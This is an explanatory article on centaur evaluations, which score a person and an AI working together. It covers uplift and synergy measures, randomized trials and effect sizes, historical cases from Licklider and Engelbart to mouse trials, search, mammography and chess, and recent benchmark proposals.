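# Centaur evaluations: measuring AI by how well people perform with it

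## What it means to score a person and an AI together

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Usually a model does the tasks alone and a program marks its answers, which gives the model's standalone score. Researchers often compare this score with that of people who did the same tasks without AI, and a benchmark that includes this comparison is called a human-parity benchmark. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine-learning researchers typically consider a problem solved once the best system, working alone, passes the human baseline. Their examples range from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, to the games of Go and StarCraft.

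In a centaur evaluation, a person and an AI system solve a task together, through a stated interface and under a stated scoring rule, and are scored as a pair. The question is then how much better the person does with the system than without it. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argued that the field should use such tests more often. Nobody in this debate proposes dropping standalone tests. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a driverless car, which has to be safe with no one at the wheel, to show that standalone tests and team tests answer different questions. They object that the field often treats the standalone question as the only one worth asking.

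### The imitation game and the Turing trap

Testing machines against people is older than machine learning. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, reads their typed answers, and tries to work out which of them is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Like a human-parity benchmark, the game puts a machine in a person's place and compares its performance with that person's, and no one in the game works with the machine.

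In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) sees an economic danger in making human likeness the goal of AI. He separates automation, in which machines do what people already do, from augmentation, in which machines let people do things they never could before. Both can raise productivity. But workers whose skills a machine can copy lose bargaining power, first in the labour market and then in politics, and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. A government could in principle share out the gains, but the people who received them would have little power to stop a later government from taking them back. The trap is the equilibrium in which people without power cannot improve their outcomes. Brynjolfsson also thinks that engineers, managers and lawmakers favour automation more than is good for society. For instance, a professor finds it easier to have students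 build a machine that copies an existing human skill than to think up a new skill, and the American tax code taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital.

Benchmarks matter here because developers improve what they measure. On the project page for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, Haupt argues that if researchers measure how language models fare on human tasks, they will make the models better at those tasks and not at working with humans. The measure is useful even if one doubts the economic argument. A hospital that intends to keep its radiologists needs to know how well they read scans with a given model, whatever happens to wages elsewhere.

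### Where the word "centaur" comes from

The centaur of Greek myth has a man's head and torso on a horse's body. Writers used the word for people joined to machines long before anyone tested a language model. Wilton (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, raised the word's history on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and another member, Garson O'Toole, found several early uses. In 1929 the novelist Booth Tarkington applied it to the drivers and stunt pilots of the day, whom he called "half-man, half-machine". In October 1969 the columnist Max Lerner warned against a new centaur that would be half man and half computer.

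The present sense of "centaur" seems to have come through chess. By December 2001, players in an online discussion group were writing "Centaur/Advanced chess" for games in which a player may consult a computer, and one had to explain the term to another. Some accounts credit the former world champion Garry Kasparov with coining it. Wilton could neither confirm nor refute that, and Kasparov himself appears to have called the game "advanced chess". *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes a chess centaur as a person and a program that analyse the position together, with the person making the final decision. In a centaur evaluation, the interface determines what the person and the AI can each see and do, and the person need not have the final say.

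### Three scores and two differences

Everything that follows rests on three numbers for the same task:

- *H*, the score of a person working alone
- *M*, the score of the AI system working alone (its standalone score)
- *T*, the team score, from the person and the system working together

Two subtractions turn these into measures of collaboration.

uplift = *T* − *H*

synergy = *T* − max(*H*, *M*)

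Uplift compares the team's performance with the person's alone, while synergy compares it with that of the better member, person or AI, working alone. Either can be negative. The distinction follows *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which uses "human augmentation" for a team that beats the person alone and "synergy" for a team that beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

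Take a person who scores 60 alone, and two models.

| | Person alone | Model alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With model A | 60 | 70 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| With model B | 60 | 80 | 78 | 18 | −2 |

With the same person and the same two models, the choice of measure decides which model ranks first. An ordinary leaderboard puts B first, 80 to 70, and so does uplift, 18 to 15. Synergy puts A first, because the person and A do better together than either does alone, while the person and B do worse together than B does alone.

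A little algebra shows where the disagreement comes from. Whenever the model alone is better than the person alone,

uplift = (*M* − *H*) + synergy.

Uplift is 10 + 5 for model A and 20 − 2 for model B. It includes the model's standalone lead over the person, so a strong enough model can produce a large uplift even if the collaboration goes badly. If the person alone outperforms the model alone, the first term is zero and uplift equals synergy.

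Which measure to use depends on the alternative to the team. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that uplift is the sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Suppose a clinic may not leave a diagnosis to a machine. It can't use model B alone, which scores 80, so it must choose between a team with B, which scores 78, and a team with A, which scores 75. It should choose the team with B. Where the model may run alone, the natural comparison is between the team and its better member, since one could simply use that member instead. In that case the buyer should use B without the person. A buyer who wants only the highest score therefore picks B in both cases, even though A has the higher synergy. A designer can use synergy to judge whether the person and the model each supply something the other lacks, and whether the way they work together makes use of it.

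Real experiments show the same split. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people judged items with the help of an AI prediction, using the same design and interface for several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, which is an uplift of 14 points and a synergy of −4. On classifying images of birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%, so uplift and synergy were both 9. Uplift was therefore higher for the hotel reviews and synergy was higher for the birds, even though the AI alone scored the same on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are weaker than the AI at a task are also poor judges of when to trust it.

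A negative synergy means that the team did worse than its better member, though it may still have beaten the other one, as the hotel-review teams did. In their 2024 paper, Vaccaro and colleagues formally define "negative synergy" more narrowly, as a team doing worse than both members, which is a much rarer and worse result. Synergy has no ordinary baseline when one member cannot do the task alone, for example when a person cannot read the language of a document or a model has no way to examine a patient. The 2024 analysis left such tasks out because it required separate scores for the person, the AI and the team.

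### Randomized trials, control groups and effect sizes

It is hard to measure how much an AI improves a person's score, because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice. If people work alone first and then with the AI, some of the improvement may come from practice. If researchers instead compare people who chose to use an AI with people who did not, those who chose it may already have been more motivated or more skilled.

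A randomized controlled trial (RCT) avoids this problem by randomly assigning each participant to work with the AI system or to a control group that works without it. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar on average in skill, motivation, and even traits that no one recorded. A difference between their average scores that is too large to be explained by chance can then be attributed to the AI. Statisticians call this difference a treatment effect. When the outcome is the task score and the control group has no AI, the average treatment effect is the uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts RCTs, which measure how access to a model affects people, with benchmarks, which assess a model's outputs against a fixed test set.

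Even in a randomised trial, members of the control group may open a chatbot on their phones, which usually makes the measured difference smaller than the true one. Some people given access to the AI may never use it. Comparing the groups as assigned therefore measures the effect of offering the system, which can be well below its effect on the people who use it. The effect of offering it is more useful to an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone, while someone who already plans to use the tool is better served by an estimate of its effect on users. The result also depends on whether the trial compares the AI with unaided work, an older tool or another AI system.

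In a randomized controlled trial that compares people working with and without AI, researchers can measure *T* and *H* but not *M*. To calculate synergy, they must also test the model alone on the same tasks, and most do not. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI, but only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

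To put such comparisons side by side, researchers need a common unit. One experiment counts correct diagnoses and another the minutes it takes to write a memo. An effect size removes the units by dividing the difference between two groups by the spread of scores within them:

effect size = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. Suppose the control group averages 60, the AI group averages 75, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 30. The effect size is the 15-point difference divided by 30, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the AI group did better than about 69% of the control group. By convention, an effect size of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In both papers, Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, a version that corrects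 for the inflated effect sizes that small samples tend to produce. They also reverse the sign for measures where lower is better, such as time or errors, so a positive number always means the group with AI did better. Synergy is calculated the same way, using the better member's average instead of the control group's.

An effect size depends on how much participants vary as well as how much they improve. If the participants had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 15-point improvement would have given an effect size of 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale does not make them equally valuable to someone making a decision.

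### Helpful and harmful uplift

"Uplift" is also used in safety testing, where it usually means help that a developer would rather its model did not give, such as bringing someone closer to making a biological weapon. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* shows that organisations use the word differently. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2024 described uplift studies as tests of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic uses the word similarly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI seldom uses it, and has applied it to the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, with no person in the comparison.

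The same guidelines recommend "treatment effect" instead, because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. This objection is fair for the everyday word, but it has less force when uplift is defined as a difference, which can be zero or negative.

Uplift is calculated the same way whether the task is helpful or harmful. A large uplift is a selling point for a coding assistant, but it is a reason to hold back the release of a model that a novice could use to culture a pathogen. Kulveit and colleagues observe that tests for dangerous capabilities are in essence already tests of a human–AI team, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

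## Earlier attempts to measure people working with machines

The idea of judging a person and a computer as a pair dates from about 1960, when people usually had to work out a whole problem before giving it to a computer, then wait for a printout. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them, and to answer fast enough to be useful in urgent decisions. He gave the example of a commander who frames a question today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and gets twenty feet of paper covered in numbers next week, after the battle is over.

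Licklider predicted that the partnership would do intellectual work much more effectively than "man alone", which is a prediction of positive uplift but not of synergy. He thought that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. Before then, he expected an interim in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. He thought this would last perhaps 15 years, though he allowed that it "may be 10 or 500".

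In the spring and summer of 1957 he also tracked his working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, for example, he spent several hours calculating, because no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. Once the results were comparable, he saw the answer in a few seconds. If a machine had done all of that 85% instantly, he would have finished the same work between six and seven times as fast. That is an upper limit for one man, who hoped he was not typical. It also leaves out something that embarrassed him more, which is that he had been choosing problems by how much clerical work they needed. A test that fixes the task in advance can't detect whether a machine helps people choose better problems.

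### Engelbart's programme

Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned a similar hope into a research plan. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) aimed to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Improvement could mean faster or better understanding, faster or better solutions, or some understanding of problems that had previously been too complex. He proposed to improve the whole system of a trained person working with tools, language and methods. In his view, this system could become more intelligent while the person's native intelligence stayed the same.

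Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces a lasting disagreement to these two works, with Licklider seeing the computer as a colleague and Engelbart seeing it as a tool. This contrast is a little too neat, because Licklider gave his computers "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, and left people to set the goals and judge the results. The two men had similar views on what to measure, since both cared about how well the person and the machine performed together.

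In one experiment that needed no computer, Engelbart and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick, wrote out a passage with it, and compared the result with ordinary handwriting and typing. The brick made them slower and less precise, and they had to write larger when they hurried. This was a crude uplift test in reverse, with the same person using a worse tool. Engelbart used it to argue that a culture with only brick-pencils would have kept different records and perhaps thought different thoughts. The experiment could show that the tool affected writing, but it could hardly show an effect on thought.

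He knew that evaluation would be difficult. He wrote that no existing theory was adequate for analysing the performance of the whole system, so progress would depend on experiments. He recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because their performance is easier to measure than that of most people who solve complex problems, since one can check whether a program works. Programmers also tackle realistic problems alone, without much reference material, and designers of coding benchmarks still benefit from both facts.

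Yet Engelbart set aside the controlled experiments he had once favoured. He now advised letting groups of four to six people build tools for their own programming, using only enough formal method to confirm improvements and compare competing inventions. He expected any progress to be obvious. If none was obvious after about a year, he thought a more scientific approach would be needed. The boldest figures in his 1962 report come from an invented demonstration, not from measurement. In it, a character named Joe says that three people with the new system are perhaps ten times as effective as three without it.

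By 1967 the group was following this plan. Engelbart, English and Rulifson (1967) explain in *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* that the developers were their own experimental subjects, an arrangement they called "bootstrapping", and that they judged each new tool by how much more effective it made them. This let them test tools on real work every day for years. But the people judging the tools had also built them, and nobody did the same work without the tools for comparison.

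### The trials of the mouse

The group ran its most careful tests on a much smaller question, how to point at a word on a screen. In the mid-1960s it compared several devices, including a light pen, a joystick, a lever worked with the knee and a small box on wheels that became the mouse. A computer recorded how quickly and accurately people selected targets. Half a century later Bill English, the engineer who built the first mouse, remembered it as "clearly, by far, the best". But the group's 1965 report to NASA, quoted in *The Time I Met Bill English, Co-Creator of the Mouse* (MacManus, 2021), found that the mouse was faster and more accurate than any other device for experienced users, while inexperienced users did better with the light pen and the knee control.

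In judging pointing devices, *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation* (English, Engelbart and Berman, 1967) gave less weight to speed and accuracy at hitting the target than to the hand's other tasks and how easily it could reach and take control of the device. Someone editing text moves constantly between pointing and typing, so a pen that is quick once in the hand can lose its advantage when the user has to keep picking it up.

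Card, English and Burr (1978), in *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, faulted the 1967 test for not showing how much its measurements varied and for ignoring the distance to the target. They ran a stricter test at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center with five Stanford undergraduates who had never used the devices, and dropped one who was much slower than the rest. In each trial, a student struck the space bar, reached for the device, moved the cursor to a highlighted word or phrase and selected it. There were 200 trials, ten for each combination of five distances and four target sizes. The students repeated them with each device, in random order, until most had stopped improving, which took four to six hours per device.

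The mouse won again. It took 1.66 seconds per selection including the reach, against 1.83 for the joystick and about 2.5 for keys that moved the cursor step by step, and it had the lowest error rate, at 5%. But a test of beginners would have missed its lead over the joystick. Card and colleagues fitted a learning curve to the positioning times, leaving out the reach:

time in block *N* = time in block 1 × *N*^(−*a*)

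A block is 20 trials, and a larger *a* means faster learning. The fitted time for the first block was almost the same for both devices, at 2.20 seconds with the mouse and 2.19 with the joystick. With *a* at 0.13 for the mouse and 0.08 for the joystick, the curves give 1.29 and 1.58 seconds by block 60. The ranking therefore depends on how much practice people have had when they are measured.

They could also explain the result. With the mouse, positioning time followed Fitts's law, a rule from earlier research on hand movements:

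time = 1.03 + 0.096 × log₂(distance ÷ target size + 0.5)

For targets that are not very close, doubling the distance adds about a tenth of a second to the time it takes to point with a mouse. This increase is close to what psychologists had found for pointing with a stylus or a finger. The user's eye and hand therefore mostly limited the speed, and a better mouse could not have been much faster.

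No comparable measure of amplified intellect followed. A pointing trial has a target, a clock and an agreed idea of success. Engelbart's larger aim combined speed, quality and the ability to solve problems nobody could solve before, and he did not say how to weigh these against each other. He also expected good tools to change how people worked, so after a few years users might no longer be doing the tasks they had been tested on. In 1967 Engelbart and his colleagues admitted that an integrated sense of what they were building "remains elusive". The measurable comparisons were between tools on narrow tasks. A benchmark can be that precise only if its task has a clear outcome, and its designers must then specify how much practice users get.

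### Search engines and the people who search

Long before chatbots, researchers in information retrieval, the study of how to find documents, found that a system's own score could differ from its value to users. Their standard test, which goes back to experiments at Cranfield in England in the 1960s, uses a fixed collection of documents, a fixed set of queries, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. A program ranks the documents and scores well if the relevant ones come near the top. Researchers call this a batch evaluation. It produces a standalone score, since no one uses the program to search during the test.

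From 1992 the American standards agency NIST organised the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups ran their systems on shared document collections. Its Interactive Track, which ran from the mid-1990s into the early 2000s, tested people using search systems. In a typical task, a searcher had about 20 minutes to find documents covering as many different answers to a question as possible. Searchers differ in skill and questions in difficulty, so the organisers balanced who used which system on which question. In 1997 they also had each group test its own system against a common control system, hoping to compare groups through it. The next year's track dropped the common control. Each group had needed its own searchers, and the few at each site were not enough for reliable comparisons between sites.

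William Hersh, Andrew Turpin and colleagues used the track to test whether ranking methods with better batch scores helped people search. In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), they chose the method with the largest batch improvement over a baseline, then gave real searchers either that method or the baseline. People using the higher-scoring method did not reliably find more answers.

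In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (2001), Turpin and Hersh found that the better search system kept its advantage on queries typed by real people, showing them more relevant documents near the top of the list. These searchers still did no better at the task, most likely because those with the other system found what they needed further down. In *User Adaptation* (2008), Smith and Kantor deliberately degraded a search engine. Their 36 searchers succeeded as often with the degraded versions as with the normal one, but they changed how they searched.

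Batch scores still have some value. *User Performance versus Precision Measures for Simple Search Tasks* (Turpin and Scholer, 2006) varied a system's batch score over a wide range and found no significant relation with the time people took to find one relevant document, but a weak one with how many they found in five minutes. People can make up for a poor ranking more easily when they have time to read on. A team benchmark should therefore record the time and effort people spend as well as score the finished task, because users may be making up for a weak system by working harder.

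### Radiologists and detection software

Medical imaging has the most developed statistics for this kind of test. In a multi-reader multi-case study, a panel of radiologists reads the same set of scans with and without a piece of software, usually weeks apart so that they forget the cases. Each reader rates how likely each scan is to show disease. A common summary of these ratings is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect reader would score 1.

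Two kinds of luck can spoil the comparison. The panel may happen to contain readers whom the software helps unusually much, or the scans may happen to suit it. Because every reader sees every scan both ways, a reader's general skill and a scan's general difficulty drop out of the difference. What remains is variation in the benefit itself. With *R* readers and *C* cases, a simple model gives

variance of the average benefit = *r*/*R* + *c*/*C* + *e*/(*R* × *C*)

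where *r* is how much the benefit varies between readers, *c* is how much it varies between cases, and *e* is what is left over. Suppose a study has four readers. Adding ten thousand scans shrinks the second and third terms almost to nothing and leaves *r*/4 untouched. A researcher who treats every reading as an independent observation will miss this, and will claim far more certainty than four people can supply.

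The area under the curve is calculated from a whole set of cases, so a single scan has no value of its own. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic Rating Analysis*, Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz (1992) measured how much each case contributes by recalculating each reader's area with one case left out at a time. They then applied a standard analysis of variance to the contributions.

The US Food and Drug Administration recommends reader studies of this sort in its guidance on detection software, alongside tests of the software alone. It therefore already asks some manufacturers for both a standalone score and an uplift.

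Computer-aided detection worked less well in clinics than the approvals had suggested. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system for mammography in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist looked at the marks after a first reading. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted such software. After adoption, radiologists at those seven correctly cleared 87.2% of healthy women, down from 90.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. They detected 84.0% of cancers, up from 80.4%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

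In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 600,000 later examinations. Their study answers much of the objection that the earlier results came from early systems that radiologists were still learning to use. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and were equally good at clearing healthy women. Neither study was a randomized trial, but these results show little sign of a large benefit.

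Whether software seems useful also depends on what it is compared with. In Britain, two readers normally examine each mammogram. Gilbert and colleagues (2008), in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, found that one reader with software caught 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it caught 199. Software that adds little to an American radiologist's performance might therefore still replace the second reader in Britain. Poor results from older software also don't show that newer systems are unhelpful. In a Swedish randomized trial of 80,033 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) reported 244 cancers detected in the group screened with AI and 203 in the group with ordinary double reading. The AI group required 44% fewer readings. The AI also decided how many radiologists should read each scan, so the trial tested this way of assigning work as well as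 the AI's ability to detect cancer.

Reader studies include a far higher share of cancers than breast screening, where only about five or six women in a thousand have cancer, and the radiologists taking part know they are being tested. False alarms that seem tolerable in such a study make up most of the alarms a radiologist sees in the clinic. If people perform better with a machine in the laboratory, that is a reason to run a field trial. A benchmark should also state how common the hard cases were.

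### Chess after Kasparov

Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in the first prominent match of advanced chess in León, Spain, in June 1998, and they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and he thought the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculation. That is plausible, and it would mean that the computer gave more help to the player who was weaker at calculation. But ten games at two different speeds are weak evidence for this.

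A better-known example is a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament, held online and open to any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

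The victory is well documented, but it doesn't fully support the moral drawn from it. No one entered the winners' programs on their own under the same conditions, so the tournament provides a *T* but no matching *M*. One event also can't separate skill at managing computers from better hardware, better preparation or luck. Kasparov's account does support the narrower claim that strength at chess was a poor guide to strength at chess with a computer.

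It is harder to tell whether a person still adds anything to a modern engine. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use engines and gives them days for a move, and nearly all games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. The human partners may contribute nothing, or they may avoid a few errors without changing the score, because good play by both sides leads to a draw anyway.

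*Modeling the Centaur*, a 2024 study of chess teams, simulated a team of Leela, a very strong engine, and Maia, a program trained to move as people do, with a selector choosing between their moves. A perfect selector would have made the team considerably better than Leela alone, so Maia sometimes had the better move. A chess expert could spot only a small share of these cases, and a trained network spotted more. Because Maia only imitates human players, the study doesn't show what a living grandmaster would add. Testing this would require running the same engine on the same hardware, with and without a human partner, and starting the games from positions unbalanced enough that a small improvement could change the result.

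## The proposals for centaur evaluations

Two position papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one in 2025 and one in 2026, proposed that AI researchers regularly test how well people and AI perform together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson approach the subject as economists and want to know how much performance a team gets from its human time and from its computing. Kulveit and colleagues are more interested in what makes an AI system a good partner, such as asking useful questions and expressing uncertainty. Both papers leave most of the testing to later work.

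### Human, interface and scoring

On its project page for the 2025 proposal, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that the designers of a centaur evaluation must specify the human, the interface and the scoring.

Designers have to decide who takes part and how much training they may have. They can recruit everyone from one pool of crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, or let each entrant bring its own person ("bring-your-own-human"). With a common pool, the same kind of person works with every model, so a difference between team scores is probably due to the models. Entrants who bring their own person will choose someone who knows the system well. This is closer to the situation of a firm that trains its staff, but a team may then win more because of the person than because of the model. The 2005 freestyle chess tournament had this weakness.

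The interface covers what the person and the model can each see and do, how they work together, and how they submit an answer. The same model can help or hurt depending on these choices. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and Chan on creative work, in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model gave feedback on what they had written. Experts did worse when the model did most of the writing.

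Designers score the finished work and may also count the resources used, with limits on time and tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit that language models read and write.) The Stanford lab treats transcripts of the sessions as optional. Researchers can use them to find out why a team failed, and other users can learn better ways of working from them.

### The centaur production function

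In economics, a production function relates output to the capital and labour that went into it. The Stanford lab applies the idea to a person working with model *i*:

*Y* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is the team's performance on the task. *K* is the budget of tokens or computing, which stands in for capital, and *L* is the number of minutes of human time. The three scores *H*, *M* and *T* are all values of this function:

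- *H* = *f*ᵢ(0, *L*)
- *M* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, 0)
- *T* = *f*ᵢ(*K*, *L*)

The lab counts both the person's uplift from the AI and the AI's uplift from the person, *T* − *M*. Synergy is the smaller of the two.

The function also gives the marginal value of human time, ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*L*, which is how much the score rises when the person spends one more minute and the token budget stays fixed. Suppose that people of equal skill work with two models on the same token budget and score as follows.

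| Minutes of human time | 0 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With model A | 50 | 62 | 70 |
| With model B | 60 | 66 | 69 |

With model A, each of the first ten minutes adds an average of 1.2 points to the score. The next ten minutes raise it from 62 to 70, an average of 0.8 points a minute. With model B, the gain is 0.6 points a minute for the first ten minutes and 0.3 for the next ten. An ordinary leaderboard, which records only the column for zero minutes, puts B ten points ahead. B is also the better choice for an office that can spare ten minutes of someone's time per task, but A is better for an office that can spare twenty.

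Tokens also have a marginal value, ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*K*. Suppose a person has already spent twenty minutes with model A, and another 100,000 tokens would raise the score from 70 to 72. If those tokens cost a dollar and the person's time costs a dollar a minute, the team should spend its next dollar on tokens, which would add 2 points. Another minute of the person's time would add at most 0.8 points, assuming returns to human time keep falling.

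A minute of a tax lawyer's time is a different input from a minute of a student's, so the curve holds only for a stated kind of person. Tokens also differ between models, both in price and in how many the same job takes, so a budget in money may be fairer than a budget in tokens for comparing models.

To measure a marginal value, researchers have to control how much time or computing each team gets. Kulveit and colleagues credit Haupt and Brynjolfsson with proposing randomized controlled trials that vary these budgets. The results in *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) suggest that records of ordinary sessions are a poor substitute. The paper compared the quality of the work with the length of the interaction in 184 finished sessions of travel planning, data analysis and literature review, and in 42 sessions of making charts from data. It measured length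 as the tokens the user wrote plus half the tokens the AI wrote, since reading is faster than writing. Longer interactions went with better literature reviews, with a correlation of 0.55, but the better chart sessions tended to be shorter.

People whose sessions were going badly may have kept writing to fix them. That is a more likely explanation of these results than a negative marginal value of extra time, which would mean that the chart-makers should have stopped sooner. Imai and colleagues did find that users in less productive sessions spent more effort clarifying, redirecting and repairing. Only a trial that randomly assigned how long people worked could separate the effect of working longer from the effect of a session going badly.

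Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Tasks to Turns*, tried to evaluate single human instructions rather than whole sessions. They saved the state of a task before an instruction and again after the work that followed it, then had a model finish the task alone from each saved point under the same conditions. This gave 506 valid comparisons from 85 sessions that began with real users. In 409 of them, the final quality was the same from both points, though finishing from the later point could take more or fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues caution that the method does not isolate the effect of the instruction, because the AI also does work between the two points.

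### Crowd workers, live products and competitions

In a plain-language summary of their paper, Haupt and Brynjolfsson describe a simple version of the test in which many people do a writing or coding task with different models and researchers compare the results. Ranking the models this way doesn't require a control group. When similar people work with each model, *H* is the same for every model, so the model with the highest team score also has the highest uplift. Researchers do need a control group to measure the uplift or to find out whether any of the models helps at all.

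The Stanford lab suggests running such tests through existing channels. On crowd-work sites, researchers can recruit people under controlled conditions and give them all the same interface and budgets. Companies can use A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare the results. These tests cover real work by actual users. They let a company learn which model is better, but to learn how much either one helps, it also has to switch the AI off for some users.

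The lab's other channel is competitions, with leaderboards for teams of people and AI. If teams shared their transcripts, model builders and users could both learn from the winners. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues separately for contests in AI evaluation generally, because they continually supply new tasks and have safeguards against leakage, where test material reaches a model before the test. Team contests would have the same advantages. However, the entrants would be keen volunteers, so their results might be a poor guide to how an average office worker would perform.

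Whichever channel they use, designers can open an existing benchmark to teams, which the lab calls a "centaurized" evaluation, or build new tasks around interaction and limited resources. Opening an existing benchmark is easier, but it may leave the person nothing to do. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports a test by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. Twelve junior accountants did four well-defined accounting tasks without AI and averaged about 37%. The best models had scored below that eighteen months earlier, but Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. A team could at best equal the model, so synergy on these tasks can't be positive. Uplift could still reach about 63 points, even if the accountants only handed in the model's answers.

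### Metrics, tiers and a test on GitHub issues

Haupt and Brynjolfsson's framework has a single output, *Y*, whose content depends on the scoring rule. Kulveit and colleagues propose 13 things to measure, in three groups.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Team task performance | quality of the result, efficiency, robustness, innovation |
| Human-centric outcomes | satisfaction, skill enhancement, cognitive load, trust calibration, agency |
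| Collaborative fluency | interaction efficiency, shared awareness, adaptability, error resilience |

Trust calibration means relying on the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Agency is the person's sense of being in control. A system can do well on one group of measures and badly on another. For instance, a tutor that supplies finished essays could raise the quality of the work while the student learns nothing.

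Kulveit and colleagues accept that no single set of weights suits every kind of collaboration. They would emphasize fluency and turn-taking when two partners write code in real time, and improvement in the text and ease of revision when a person edits an AI's draft. When the AI recommends and a person decides, they care most about how well the person judges when to overrule it. When the AI decides and a person supervises, they would measure how many errors the supervisor catches and how long the supervisor can stay attentive. Varying the weights in this way is sensible, but it gives up the single ranking that makes ordinary benchmarks so popular with developers.

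They also propose three tiers of testing. Standalone benchmarks, which are fast and cheap, would screen for basic capability. Designers would then use surrogates, AI models that stand in for people, to try out many versions of a collaborative system at moderate cost. Tests with real participants would come last, for systems close to deployment or for establishing how well teams do in a new field. Most versions of a model would never reach that tier, which is a large part of their answer to the complaint that human studies are expensive.

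For a first benchmark, they suggest taking real issues from open-source software projects on GitHub. An issue is a reported bug or a request for a change. Developers would work on them under four conditions:

- a person alone
- an AI alone
- a person and an AI working at the same time
- a person and an AI working asynchronously, taking turns rather than working side by side

Researchers would count the issues resolved, measure code quality by test coverage and reviewer acceptance, and record the time taken. They would also log how often participants accepted or overrode the AI's suggestions and whether those decisions were right. Participants would solve other problems without help before and after the session, to show whether their own skill had changed.

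Unlike most trials, this one would measure *M* as well as *H*, and would give two values of *T*, so researchers could calculate both uplift and synergy. Because the model would stay the same, the difference between the two team scores would show how much the way of working together matters. The people working alone would also need to take the skill tests, since anyone may improve after an afternoon of fixing bugs. The issues would have to be recent, because the published fix for an old one may be in the model's training data.

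### How far the evidence supports the main claims

Both papers start from the claim that benchmarks steer research. Kulveit and colleagues cite the ImageNet contest in image recognition as an example. The proposals also depend on the assumption that raising an AI's standalone scores won't make it a good partner for people, and that raising team scores will.

Some evidence suggests that standalone scores are not enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and others, who showed in 2021 that the most accurate AI is not always the most useful teammate. In *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), models wrote advice for a weaker model, and the model that was best at doing the work itself was not the best adviser on five of seven tasks. The advice went only to models, and people may use it differently.

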